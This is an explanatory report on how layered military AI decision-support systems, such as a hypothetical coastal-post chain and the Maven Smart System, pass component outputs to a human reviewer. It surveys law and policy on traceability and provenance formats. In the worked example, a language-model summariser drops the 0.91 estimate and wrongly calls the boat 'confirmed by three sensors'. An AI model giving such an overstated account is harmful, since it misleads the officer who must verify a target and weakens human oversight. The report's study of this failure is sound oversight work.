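# Showing a human reviewer what each component contributes in layered military AI systems

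## How layered military AI systems pass information up to a human decision

A layered military AI system is a chain of programs, some of which use the results of others, that produces a final recommendation for a person to accept or reject. For example, one program finds objects in camera images and another tracks them over time. Later programs combine reports from several sensors, rank the results and describe them in writing. Each program, or component, does its own task without step-by-step human direction and passes its result to the larger system. The officer or analyst making the decision usually sees the final recommendation. Whether they can also find out what each component contributed depends on how engineers built the system.

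Most layered military AI systems are decision support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes these as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers, and dates them to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on complex decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training models on data, and one platform may now include image recognisers, signal analysers and a large language model, which generates text.

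Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) limit decision support to cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision, which excludes physical control such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a swarm of drones. In practice the two kinds of system can be very close, because a decision support system may connect directly to a weapon once a person has pressed "approve".

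### A boat approaches a coastal post

This section uses the example of a coastal surveillance post outside a naval harbour. The post and all its numbers are invented. Near dusk, a boat about twelve metres long, broadcasting no identification, turns towards the harbour mouth. An officer has to decide whether the boat is hostile and whether to send a patrol vessel to intercept it. Information about the boat reaches the officer through six components.

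The camera classifier takes in video from a mast, crops each frame to the boat and compares the result with patterns learned from labelled pictures. It outputs a label, "armed fast craft", with a confidence score of 0.81. It does not pass on the picture or the runner-up label, "fishing boat", which scored 0.15. The output also omits that the light was poor and that much of the score came from an upright shape on the foredeck, which might be a gun mount or a net winch.

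A confidence score is the number a component attaches to its result. A score of 0.81 can be read as an 81 per cent chance only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and found that, of all the boats that scored about 0.81, roughly 81 in 100 were armed fast craft. Without that check, a higher score means little more than a better fit to the label.

The radar tracker receives a new set of echoes with each turn of the antenna. It links the echoes that seem to come from one object into a track, a record that follows the object over time. This track gives the boat's position, a steady course for the harbour mouth and a speed of 24 knots. The tracker discards faint echoes, treating them as waves. When a ferry hid the boat for forty seconds, the tracker joined the line before the gap to the line after it. It doesn't pass on the fact that this join was a guess, so the officer's map shows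 one unbroken line.

Many boats carry a navigation radar, and an antenna at the post picks up the pulses. The radio-emission classifier compares the pulses' frequency and timing with a library of known radars and returns the closest match, a model common on patrol craft, with a score of 0.62. It does not send up the age of that library entry. It also leaves out the second-closest match, a commercial radar popular with fishing crews, which scored 0.33.

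Next, the fusion engine takes these three results, matches them to the same boat and combines them into one estimate. Its method is simple. It starts from odds of 1 to 20 that an unidentified boat on this approach is hostile. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each report, meaning how much more probable the report is if the boat is hostile than if it is not. The camera's label counts for 10, the fast direct course for 4 and the radio match for 5:

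1/20 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 equal a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the three reports are independent given whether the boat is hostile, and the output doesn't include that assumption. The engine passes up the track, the camera's label, the number of sensors and "hostile, 0.91", but drops the three ratios and the starting odds. It had already discarded the camera's score of 0.81, because it treats all labels that score above 0.7 the same way, so a score of 0.71 or 0.99 would also have produced 0.91.

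The threat-ranking module receives the fused estimate for every boat in the area, along with speeds and distances, and sorts the boats by threat. This boat, four nautical miles out and ten minutes from the harbour mouth, comes first of six. The ranking gives only the order, so the officer cannot tell from it whether the second boat is nearly as worrying as the first or not worrying at all.

Finally, a language model turns the top record into prose: "Armed fast craft, hostile, confirmed by three sensors. Ten minutes from harbour. Recommend interception." This summary omits the 0.91 and adds the word "confirmed", which is wrong because only the camera produced a label that mentions weapons.

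The officer reads a summary of three short sentences and decides. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Wood and colleagues list it among the more common objections to AI in decision support, alongside a bias towards taking action. The officer would find it hard to resist here because the summary contains nothing to check.

The officer's room to decide also depends on whether they are "in the loop", where nothing happens until a person acts, or "on the loop", where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. According to a Bloomberg News story carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine treats the human in the loop as current practice and discusses future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At the post, the patrol vessel stays at the pier until an officer in the loop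 approves the interception. If the officer is on the loop, the order might go out after thirty seconds unless they cancel it, so an officer who is still opening the camera image when the time runs out has in effect approved it.

### Two things called "input"

The "inputs" to a recommendation can mean either component inputs or source data. Component inputs are what the components pass on for the larger system to use, such as the label "armed fast craft", a track or a radio match. Source data is what the components worked from, such as video frames, radar echoes or recorded pulses. Designers can truthfully say that a screen displays the inputs even if it shows only one of the two.

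A reviewer needs to see the component inputs to notice disagreement or weak support. An officer who saw that the radio match was 0.62, with a fishing crew's radar as the next closest match, would read the summary differently. Officers can read this information in seconds, without special training in signals.

They are of little help when the component itself has gone wrong. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to the coastal post, in which a classifier on a submarine's periscope looks at a fishing boat and gives "military" and "civilian" scores too close to support a decision. A heatmap over the image, marking the areas that raised the score, shows that the classifier relied on the boat's harpoon. A person who sees the harpoon can settle the matter quickly, but could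 not do so from the two scores alone. The case is an illustration by engineers from a sensor manufacturer and a German research institute rather than a trial with real crews, so it shows that the problem is easy to imagine, but not that heatmaps fix it.

Source data has its own drawbacks. Few officers can read raw radar pulses, nobody with ten minutes will go through all the video, and the reviewer may not have permission to open the data. Components higher up also work from the output of other components. The ranking module, for example, receives a fused estimate and no images, so an officer who checks what the ranking is based on finds that estimate and has to go down two more steps to reach the image of the foredeck.

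### The Maven Smart System

The best-known real system with this layered structure is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the data company Palantir develops. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort launched in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises, and calls it an AI-based decision support system. The version used in those exercises draws sensor data from many sources, applies computer-vision algorithms that help soldiers identify and choose targets, and carries strike requests through the chain of command for approval.

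Several details in that study matter to anyone reviewing the system's final output. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and a contractor, ECS Federal, added and removed suppliers during the work. Development ran in 90-day cycles. The image detector that produces a label this month may therefore differ from last month's and may come from a different company. Soldiers also told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm's performance worsen as the weather changed and had worked with developers to improve it, which they could do because they were close enough to the component to notice the change. The system also restricts data and adapts the interface according to a user's role or clearance. This is sensible for security, but it means that two people approving the same target may not see the same material.

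Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Presumably some of those 2,000 carried information by hand from one step to the next, and some of them noticed things along the way.

Public demonstrations show the steps after detection. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a target the AI has detected, compare nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and then watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes after conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026, adds that customers can automate parts of the platform up to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials,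 soldiers on the ground gave that approval on a tablet or a phone, and evidence from six components is hard to fit on a phone screen.

Language models are now part of the chain too. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic's model Claude has helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets inside Maven. A case from logistics is better described. For *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. According to The Vanguard USA's account of the interview, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, one tool built inside Maven gives the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. It does the same job as the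 last component at the coastal post, but for cargo flows instead of boats.

Maven is now a standard tool. A senior Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands on 1 October. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At the same September conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This figure is an official's claim, given without details of how many of those targets an algorithm found first or what the approving officers could see.

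Most of the public record has the same gap. Officials and the vendor supply the descriptions, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. Stanley has also spoken of a "golden thread" joining sensor data, aggregation, visualisation and decision-making, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). This is an aim, and it helps a reviewer only if they can trace a decision back through those stages to the sensor data.

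### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced another layer, called Agent Network. The Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that will "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's command-and-control software, which is also the basis of Maven, and on orchestration technology from a smaller firm, Lumbra. Three regional commands are partners in the project. The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

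The CDAO, the Pentagon office that leads the project, describes its planned scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that humans are to stay in "supervisory roles". Supervising is not quite the same as deciding, and it is unclear from the announcement which of the two a given officer will do.

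The release promises testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but does not explain how a commander could trace an option back to the agents that produced it. This may be difficult. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence intelligence security official, not directly affiliated with the programme, who said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. One unnamed official's comment is weak evidence about a system still in development, but the concern fits the design. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the lead office the "Super Intelligence Office" and said that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

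*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents change the human operator's role. In older systems, a classifier identifies a target, a separate fusion system estimates its position, and a human operator combines the results. The operator is slow but handles the input from every component. In the design the paper proposes for the Brazilian armed forces, a coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks, assigns them to specialised agents and assembles the answer. People no longer routinely see the input from each component, so the system needs a deliberate way to show them. The proposed design presents each threat estimate with the chain of evidence behind it, and a human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. This is a concept paper, and nobody has yet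 built a prototype to test whether the evidence chain works with real data.

### What a reviewer has to find out

Anneken and colleagues argue that people need transparency both at each layer of a multi-layered system and in how the layers combine, and they call this highly challenging. The officer at the coastal post needs this transparency to answer three questions.

1. What did each component report? The camera classifier gave "armed fast craft" at 0.81, with "fishing boat" behind it. The tracker gave a fast, direct course. The radio classifier gave a patrol-craft radar at 0.62.
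2. On what basis? The camera's label rests on an upright shape in poor light, the track on a guess about which boat came out from behind the ferry, and the radio match on a library entry of unknown age.
3. How much did it matter? Take away the camera's label and the sum becomes 1/20 × 4 × 5 = 1, which is even odds. The estimate falls from 0.91 to 0.50, so a good part of the case for interception depends on whether that shape is a gun mount or a net winch.

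## What law, policy and doctrine require a reviewer to be able to see

Most rules on military AI require a person to exercise judgment, but few specify what that person must be able to see. None of the main US, NATO or UN texts gives the officer at the coastal post an express right to see the camera's score, the radio classifier's second choice or the guess in the radar track. Some support such a right indirectly, and the older law on attacks supports it better than most of the newer AI policy.

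### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts the duty of precaution as customary international law, which binds every state.

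"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so an officer with an hour has to check more than an officer with ninety seconds. The duty covers only attacks, and sending a patrol vessel to look at a boat is not an attack. At the coastal post, it would therefore arise only in an armed conflict, once someone proposed to fire.

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations, applies this law to decision support systems. The ICRC argues that commanders and planners must assess all sources of available information, and that relying solely on one system's output to judge whether an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation".

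That is a problem for layered architectures, which turn many sources into one output. An officer who reads "confirmed by three sensors" may believe they have consulted three sources when they have read only one summary. In his study, Holland Michel similarly worries that merging several analyses leaves the user able only to approve or reject the result.

The ICRC recommends that users be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs, taking into account its uncertainties, assumptions and biases. It also suggests designing systems so that users have the time and means to check an output against another source of information. At the coastal post, understanding the output would mean knowing that the camera's label is based on an upright shape in poor light. To challenge it, the officer would need a way to reject that label and see the estimate fall to 0.50. A cross-check would need a source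 the fusion engine has not already used, such as a call to the harbour office or a look through binoculars. Comparing the camera's label with the radio match is useful, but it is not a separate check because the 0.91 estimate already includes both.

These recommendations are not legally binding, but the duty to verify is. That duty requires only what is feasible, and an officer cannot feasibly look at a picture that the system was designed to discard. It would be strange if a state could reduce its officers' duties by showing them less. One reply is that Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, which can include the choice of a targeting system. This argument rests on the treaty's wording, which does not mention software.

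### Directive 3000.09 and the principles on traceability

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

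The directive is more specific about interfaces. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, get feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The requirement for status feedback is weak. A green light showing that the radar tracker is running would arguably satisfy it, but the officer still wouldn't know that the tracker had joined two lines by guesswork.

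The directive requires the Pentagon to verify hardware and software, run realistic trials, and test again after changes. The trials must show that the system works as expected against an enemy who adapts. These tests assess the weapon system as a whole, so it can pass with a poor radio classifier if the camera and radar usually compensate. The officer would not learn of that weakness from the test result.

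The directive's scope may matter more than its wording. It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous systems include weapons that use autonomy to identify, track or prioritise possible targets, so a camera classifier built into a weapon is covered. It is less clear whether the directive covers a separate platform that recommends a target and then sends the approved order to someone else's weapon, which is close to what Maven does.

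Two sets of principles apply more broadly, to military AI in general. Under the "traceable" principle in the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Under NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review procedures.

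Both principles could cover every component at the coastal post. But "relevant personnel" may mean only the engineers, and "appropriately" leaves the amount of detail open. A defence ministry could comply by keeping thorough files on each classifier, even if the officer never sees them. An auditor could use the files to establish how the camera classifier was trained, but they could not show that tonight's label came from a shape on the foredeck.

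Allies also describe the human's role differently. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the US phrase with the UK's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three are based on the same humanitarian law, but they imply different procedures, training and audits.

The article describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's model with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The author argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet contain an answer. Even with a clear answer, the commander would not know what the 0.94 was based on, since none of the three phrases mentions it.

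### The doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but the revision is not public, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Public knowledge of the revision comes from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The quoted passages warn the military to "avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and make commanders responsible for adherence to the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking.

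None of the quoted passages requires a system to show a commander how it reached a recommendation. The doctrine acknowledges that AI in targeting calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but according to Bloomberg it does not introduce any. It also anticipates that AI will compare target data from several platforms to corroborate them. This could catch errors, but another component would be doing the cross-checking, and a reviewer who sees only "corroborated" would have the same problem as the officer who saw "confirmed".

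President Trump issued the second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It tells national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. News searches turn up no revised version, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it.

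The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term. Controllability, for example, means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum has no equivalent requirement that users be able to trace or explain an output. An updated directive could still keep the 2023 interface provisions, since nothing in the memorandum conflicts with them.

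One clause of the memorandum, which applies more directly to components, requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. In a system like Maven, with its many suppliers and frequent updates, someone in government should therefore know when a supplier makes a major change to a detector, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the officer who reads the detector's labels.

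The department's software rules are similar in this respect. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance in force since 8 September requires teams to record the AI models, versions and main datasets they use to generate or test software. Those records are for assessing risk in the software, not for approving a target.

### Senator Kelly's amendment

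The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, comes closer than any other US text to requiring what a reviewer needs. One provision would require systems to give operators "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" to understand and oversee what the system does. Another would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for someone to review an engagement afterwards.

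The bill does not define "decision logic". In a layered architecture, the sensible reading includes how the component inputs led to the recommendation. The logic of the last component alone would be of little use at the coastal post, where that component only writes the summary. A contractor might prefer a narrower reading and supply a general description of the algorithm in a manual. The bill would also allow excuses for not complying, because its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

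The bill's scope is wider than the directive's. Its design requirements cover any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, which would include Maven. The certification requirement covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The bill also calls for published standards for testing the AI components of autonomous weapons, which would help testers more than officers. It would give operators a way to report inadequate interfaces without fear of reprisal.

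Kelly then added a provision to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, say it would write Directive 3000.09 into law and so limit what the President's memorandum could change. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and incorporates substantial parts of Kelly's own bill.

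According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the committee's text requires systems to give controllers "adequate monitoring data" and to keep records of target selection data and logic. If the summary is accurate, this is a significant change from Kelly's bill, which would have given operators the decision logic while they were working. The committee's text mentions logic only for records. "Monitoring data" might include the classifier's score and its second choice, or it might be only a green light.

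Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the measure would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would give the directive's phrase the force of law.

A House subcommittee's markup addresses decision support more directly. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and recommendations to engage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording describes the coastal post's system well, but the Pentagon would decide what the guidelines say.

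None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing of 17 November, reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50–46 in July and that the Senate had not taken it up since. The House passed its own version 216–212. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and both bills expire unless Congress enacts a final version by 3 January 2027. Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate wording, is in line to chair the committee from then, so a similar provision has a fair chance of returning. Kelly himself voted against the defence bill in committee, citing its cost and a lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

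### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks run by consensus, so any state can block an agreement, and they had produced no binding rules by the end of 2025. The expert group's mandate was to draft the elements of a possible instrument and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. That conference can open negotiations on a binding instrument only if no state objects.

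Forty-two states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group in September 2025, according to The Cove. Campaigners regard this as a stronger safeguard than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". It could support an argument that reviewers should see what each component contributed, since an officer who cannot tell why a boat ranks first has little control over the result. The statement doesn't settle how much an officer must see, and the United States has not adopted the phrase.

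An agreement would apply to the coastal post only indirectly, because the group's subject is autonomous weapons. An officer in the loop uses a decision support system, which the talks mostly don't cover. The on-the-loop version is closer to the group's subject, particularly if it sends an order to fire rather than to intercept.

### When the parts can be explained but the whole cannot

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, has raised the legal question about layered architectures most directly. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he considers linked AI systems that each contribute to a composite output. He asks whether the composite is legally unacceptable if it cannot be explained, even though what each system produced can be.

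He does not answer this outright, but refers the reader to two questions he posed earlier. The first is whether a process can count as discriminating if its outcome cannot be explained, given that the law prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The second is whether good test results are enough, since a system might reach right answers for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning might later produce a disastrous answer.

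Suppose the engineers at the coastal post replace the fusion engine's multiplication with a neural network trained on past encounters. The officer can still find out what each component reported and on what basis. But it is much harder to say how much the camera's label mattered, because nobody can remove it by crossing out a 10 and multiplying again. Suppose also that in tests the network called 200 boats hostile and was right about 180 of them. That result may justify using the network, but the officer cannot tell from it whether the network is wrong about this boat.

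An unexplained composite score is probably not unlawful in itself. Humanitarian law restricts what people may attack and obliges them to verify the target, but it has no general rule that they must be able to explain their software. They must still be able to verify the target without that explanation. An officer who opens the image and sees a net winch has checked evidence about the target without understanding the network, while an officer who has only the 0.91 score has not. Access to component inputs and source data therefore matters more when nobody can explain how the system combined them.

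This does not resolve the second worry. The network might have learned to treat any boat that turns in at dusk as hostile, because three such boats in its training data were hostile. The officer could check every component, find nothing wrong and still receive a bad estimate. Only tests of the whole chain, including tests with boats at dusk, are likely to expose that error.

Boothby is more definite about who must check that a system is lawful. The state must decide this before acquiring the system, so he thinks commanders are entitled to assume that the systems they receive comply with the law. This extends to AI that supports human decisions, within any limits set by the legal review or the concept-of-use document, which describes how units may use the system. His position has much to recommend it, because nobody can audit a neural network in ten minutes, and a reviewer with months and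 test data has a much better chance.

The ICRC, by contrast, wants users to exercise "sufficient independent scrutiny" of what a system produces. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Boothby is discussing whether a commander may use the system, while the ICRC is discussing whether a commander may act on a particular output. Similarly, a soldier may assume that an issued rifle is lawful but must still check whom they are aiming at. The analogy is limited because a classifier, unlike a rifle, suggests targets, so the user relies on the state-approved system for a large part of that check.

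Boothby's conditions are also hard to meet without information about components. If the concept-of-use document allows the camera classifier only in good light, the officer can respect that limit only if the system reports when the light is poor. Boothby also notes that a change in a system's intended use calls for fresh legal advice, and The Cove describes an ongoing debate over whether updating, retraining or replacing a model should trigger a new review. An officer who cannot see which version of the software produced a label cannot tell whether the state's review still covers that version.

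Boothby and the ICRC disagree about how much testing can achieve. Boothby wants testers to work from a complete list of the things that can make an AI system fail, and to establish whether the system will reliably notify the operator when it is not working as designed. The ICRC accepts that machine learning systems can fail in ways that are "impossible to anticipate in testing". If the ICRC is right, no such list can be complete, and Boothby relies too much on the state's approval. An officer at the post then has to do some of the checking, and needs to see what the components reported.

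| Instrument | Duty | Are component inputs covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law on precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Not by name, but often necessary for verifying |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allow human judgment, provide an understandable interface, test the system | No, only system status |
| US and NATO AI principles | Make AI traceable and understandable | Possibly, though records held elsewhere may suffice |
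| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Avoid over-reliance on AI output | Not in the published quotations |
| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | No, but government must approve material changes |
| Kelly's own bill (not law) | Show operators the decision logic and keep records | Yes, on a sensible reading |
| Senate committee text (not law) | Provide monitoring data and keep records of selection logic | Probably in the records, unclear on the screen |
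| UN talks | No binding duty by the end of 2025 | No, and decision support is largely outside the talks |
| ICRC recommendations (not binding) | Let users understand, challenge and cross-check outputs | Yes, in effect |

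## Recording what each component contributes, and what to do when it cannot be passed on

Current laws and policies largely let engineers decide what a component records. Engineers make that choice early, when they define the fields of the messages that components send one another. If the camera classifier at the coastal post never records its runner-up label, "fishing boat", no screen or approval procedure added later can show it to the officer.

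It makes sense for engineers to first list the components, then draw which output feeds which input, and then mark the points where a person reviews the result. They can then decide what record should travel with each component input, since its contents depend on who will read it and what that person can stop.

### Listing the components and drawing the connections

The list has to be more detailed than a navy's list of purchased products, since one product may contain a detector, a tracker and a ranking module. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, point out that a system can have some autonomous functions without being autonomous as a whole. They want developers to specify which component functions are autonomous, what limits apply and how those limits work in practice. Their essay is opinion rather than research, but its questions make a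 good template. The entry for the camera classifier might read "labels boats without human direction; approved for good light only; nothing stops it from issuing labels at dusk."

Small pieces of software belong on the list too. At the post, these include the filter that discards faint radar echoes, the rule that treats all camera scores above 0.7 alike, and the standing instructions to the language model. Each can alter the recommendation, and an engineer can change it without touching what the supplier calls the AI.

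Next comes the drawing. The Open Geospatial Consortium, which writes standards for location data, outlines a simple chain for surveillance video. In OGC's workflow, software extracts moving objects from the video, encodes the detections in a standard form, links them into tracks and analyses the tracks. The coastal post's chain has branches, so its drawing has more arrows:

- video → camera classifier → label and score → fusion engine
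- radar echoes → radar tracker → track → fusion engine
- radio pulses → radio-emission classifier → match and score → fusion engine
- fusion engine → track, label, number of sensors, "hostile, 0.91" → threat-ranking module
- threat-ranking module → top record → language model
- language model → three sentences → officer

Labeling each arrow with what it carries shows where information stops. The fusion engine receives the camera's score but does not pass it on, and the classifier does not pass on the video. Engineers should also draw connections that carry instructions instead of results. If the tracker controls where the camera points, for example, the fusion engine may be treating their two reports as more independent than they are.

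Design documents go out of date, so engineers should check them against the running system. They can replay a recorded approach, switch off one component at a time and note which later outputs change. Maven is developed in 90-day cycles, and its suppliers join and leave, which is a good reason to repeat the test at every release.

### Marking the review points

A review point is a place in the chain where a named person can inspect component inputs and stop or change what follows. The coastal post has only one, because only the officer at the end can hold back the patrol vessel. A radar operator placed directly after the tracker could provide another, by cutting the track at the forty-second gap before the fusion engine used it. That would take one more trained person on every watch, so it makes sense only if bad joins are common enough to justify the extra person.

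Annett and Giordano would give components more latitude to aggregate intelligence or classify sensor data, but would require immediate human evaluation when a component designates a target. This distinction is hard to apply in a layered architecture, because the camera's label is sensor classification and also a large part of the evidence for designating the boat as a target.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) suggests that a system should automatically send ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review. At the post, a rule could refer a case to the duty commander whenever a civilian label scored above 0.10. This boat's second-highest label, "fishing boat", scored 0.15, so the rule would refer the case, but only if the system still had that score when the rule ran.

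### The component record

Every component input should travel with a record of nine fields. For the camera's report on the boat, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CAM1-0873 |
| Time | Frame captured 18:42:07, label issued 18:42:08 |
| Sensor | Mast camera 1 |
| Model version | Boat classifier 3.2, in service since 2 September |
| Result | "Armed fast craft" |
| Rejected alternatives | "Fishing boat" 0.15, all other labels together 0.04 |
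| Score | 0.81, never compared with outcomes in poor light |
| Processing history | Cropped to the boat, brightened, classified; the upright shape on the foredeck raised the score most |
| Pointer to source data | Frame 51204, kept for 90 days, with a fingerprint of the file |

The record includes two times because a new label can be based on an old picture. The remark beside the score is there so that the reader doesn't treat 0.81 as a probability. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the frame. A pointer is of little use if the frame is gone, so somebody has to pay for storage and decide how long to keep the frame.

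Other components fill in the same fields. The tracker's rejected alternative is that the boats seen before and after the ferry are different boats, and its processing history should include the forty seconds without echoes. The radio classifier's history needs the age of its library entry. The fusion engine lists the identifiers of the three records it used, the starting odds and the likelihood ratios, so an officer can trace the 0.91 back to the foredeck. The ranking module should pass on the threat values it sorted by, so the officer can see how close the second boat came to ranking first.

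Components higher up have to pass on the identifiers and leave the earlier records unaltered, but they don't have to copy everything in those records into their own output. An empty field needs a reason, such as "not produced", "not kept", "too large to send", "withheld from this user" or "supplier does not disclose". Without one, an officer who finds a blank under rejected alternatives could easily conclude that there weren't any.

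Braga and colleagues propose measuring traceability as the fraction of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. This measure suits an acceptance test because a program can follow the identifiers and count the broken chains, but it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. The summary at the coastal post would pass if all its identifiers were in place, even though the word "confirmed" would still be wrong.

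### What existing formats already carry

Engineers don't have to invent a format for all this, though they will probably have to combine several existing ones. The most general is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where information came from. *PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013) builds every description from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a video frame or a label. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and running software can be an agent. At the post, the classification activity used frame 51204 and generated the label. Classifier 3.2 was the agent responsible, acting on behalf of the navy unit that runs it.

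PROV has a separate relation for derivation, which means that one entity influenced the making of another. W3C warns that a chain of use and generation is not enough to establish derivation. Its example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. At the coastal post, the fusion engine similarly reads the camera's exact score, 0.81, but uses only the fact that it is above 0.7. An automatic log of what each program read would list 0.81 among the engine's inputs and so make the exact score look more important than it was. PROV does not specify how to tell when a derivation exists, so someone who knows the fusion engine has to declare it.

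PROV is general-purpose, so it has no built-in field for a confidence score or a rejected label, but engineers can add these through its extension points. It can also record the provenance of a provenance record, so a reviewer can find out which program wrote the record and when.

STANAG 4676, NATO's tracking standard, is narrower. NATO describes its aim as interoperability in producing, exchanging and exploiting tracking data among intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems. NATO's (2014) technical document for the standard includes a data model and notes on implementing a "Lineage Class". The coastal track lacks lineage. The implementation guide (NATO, 2022) runs to 192 pages, so a buyer still has much to check when a supplier claims to support the standard. The buyer could ask the supplier to track a boat past a ferry and then show the lineage.

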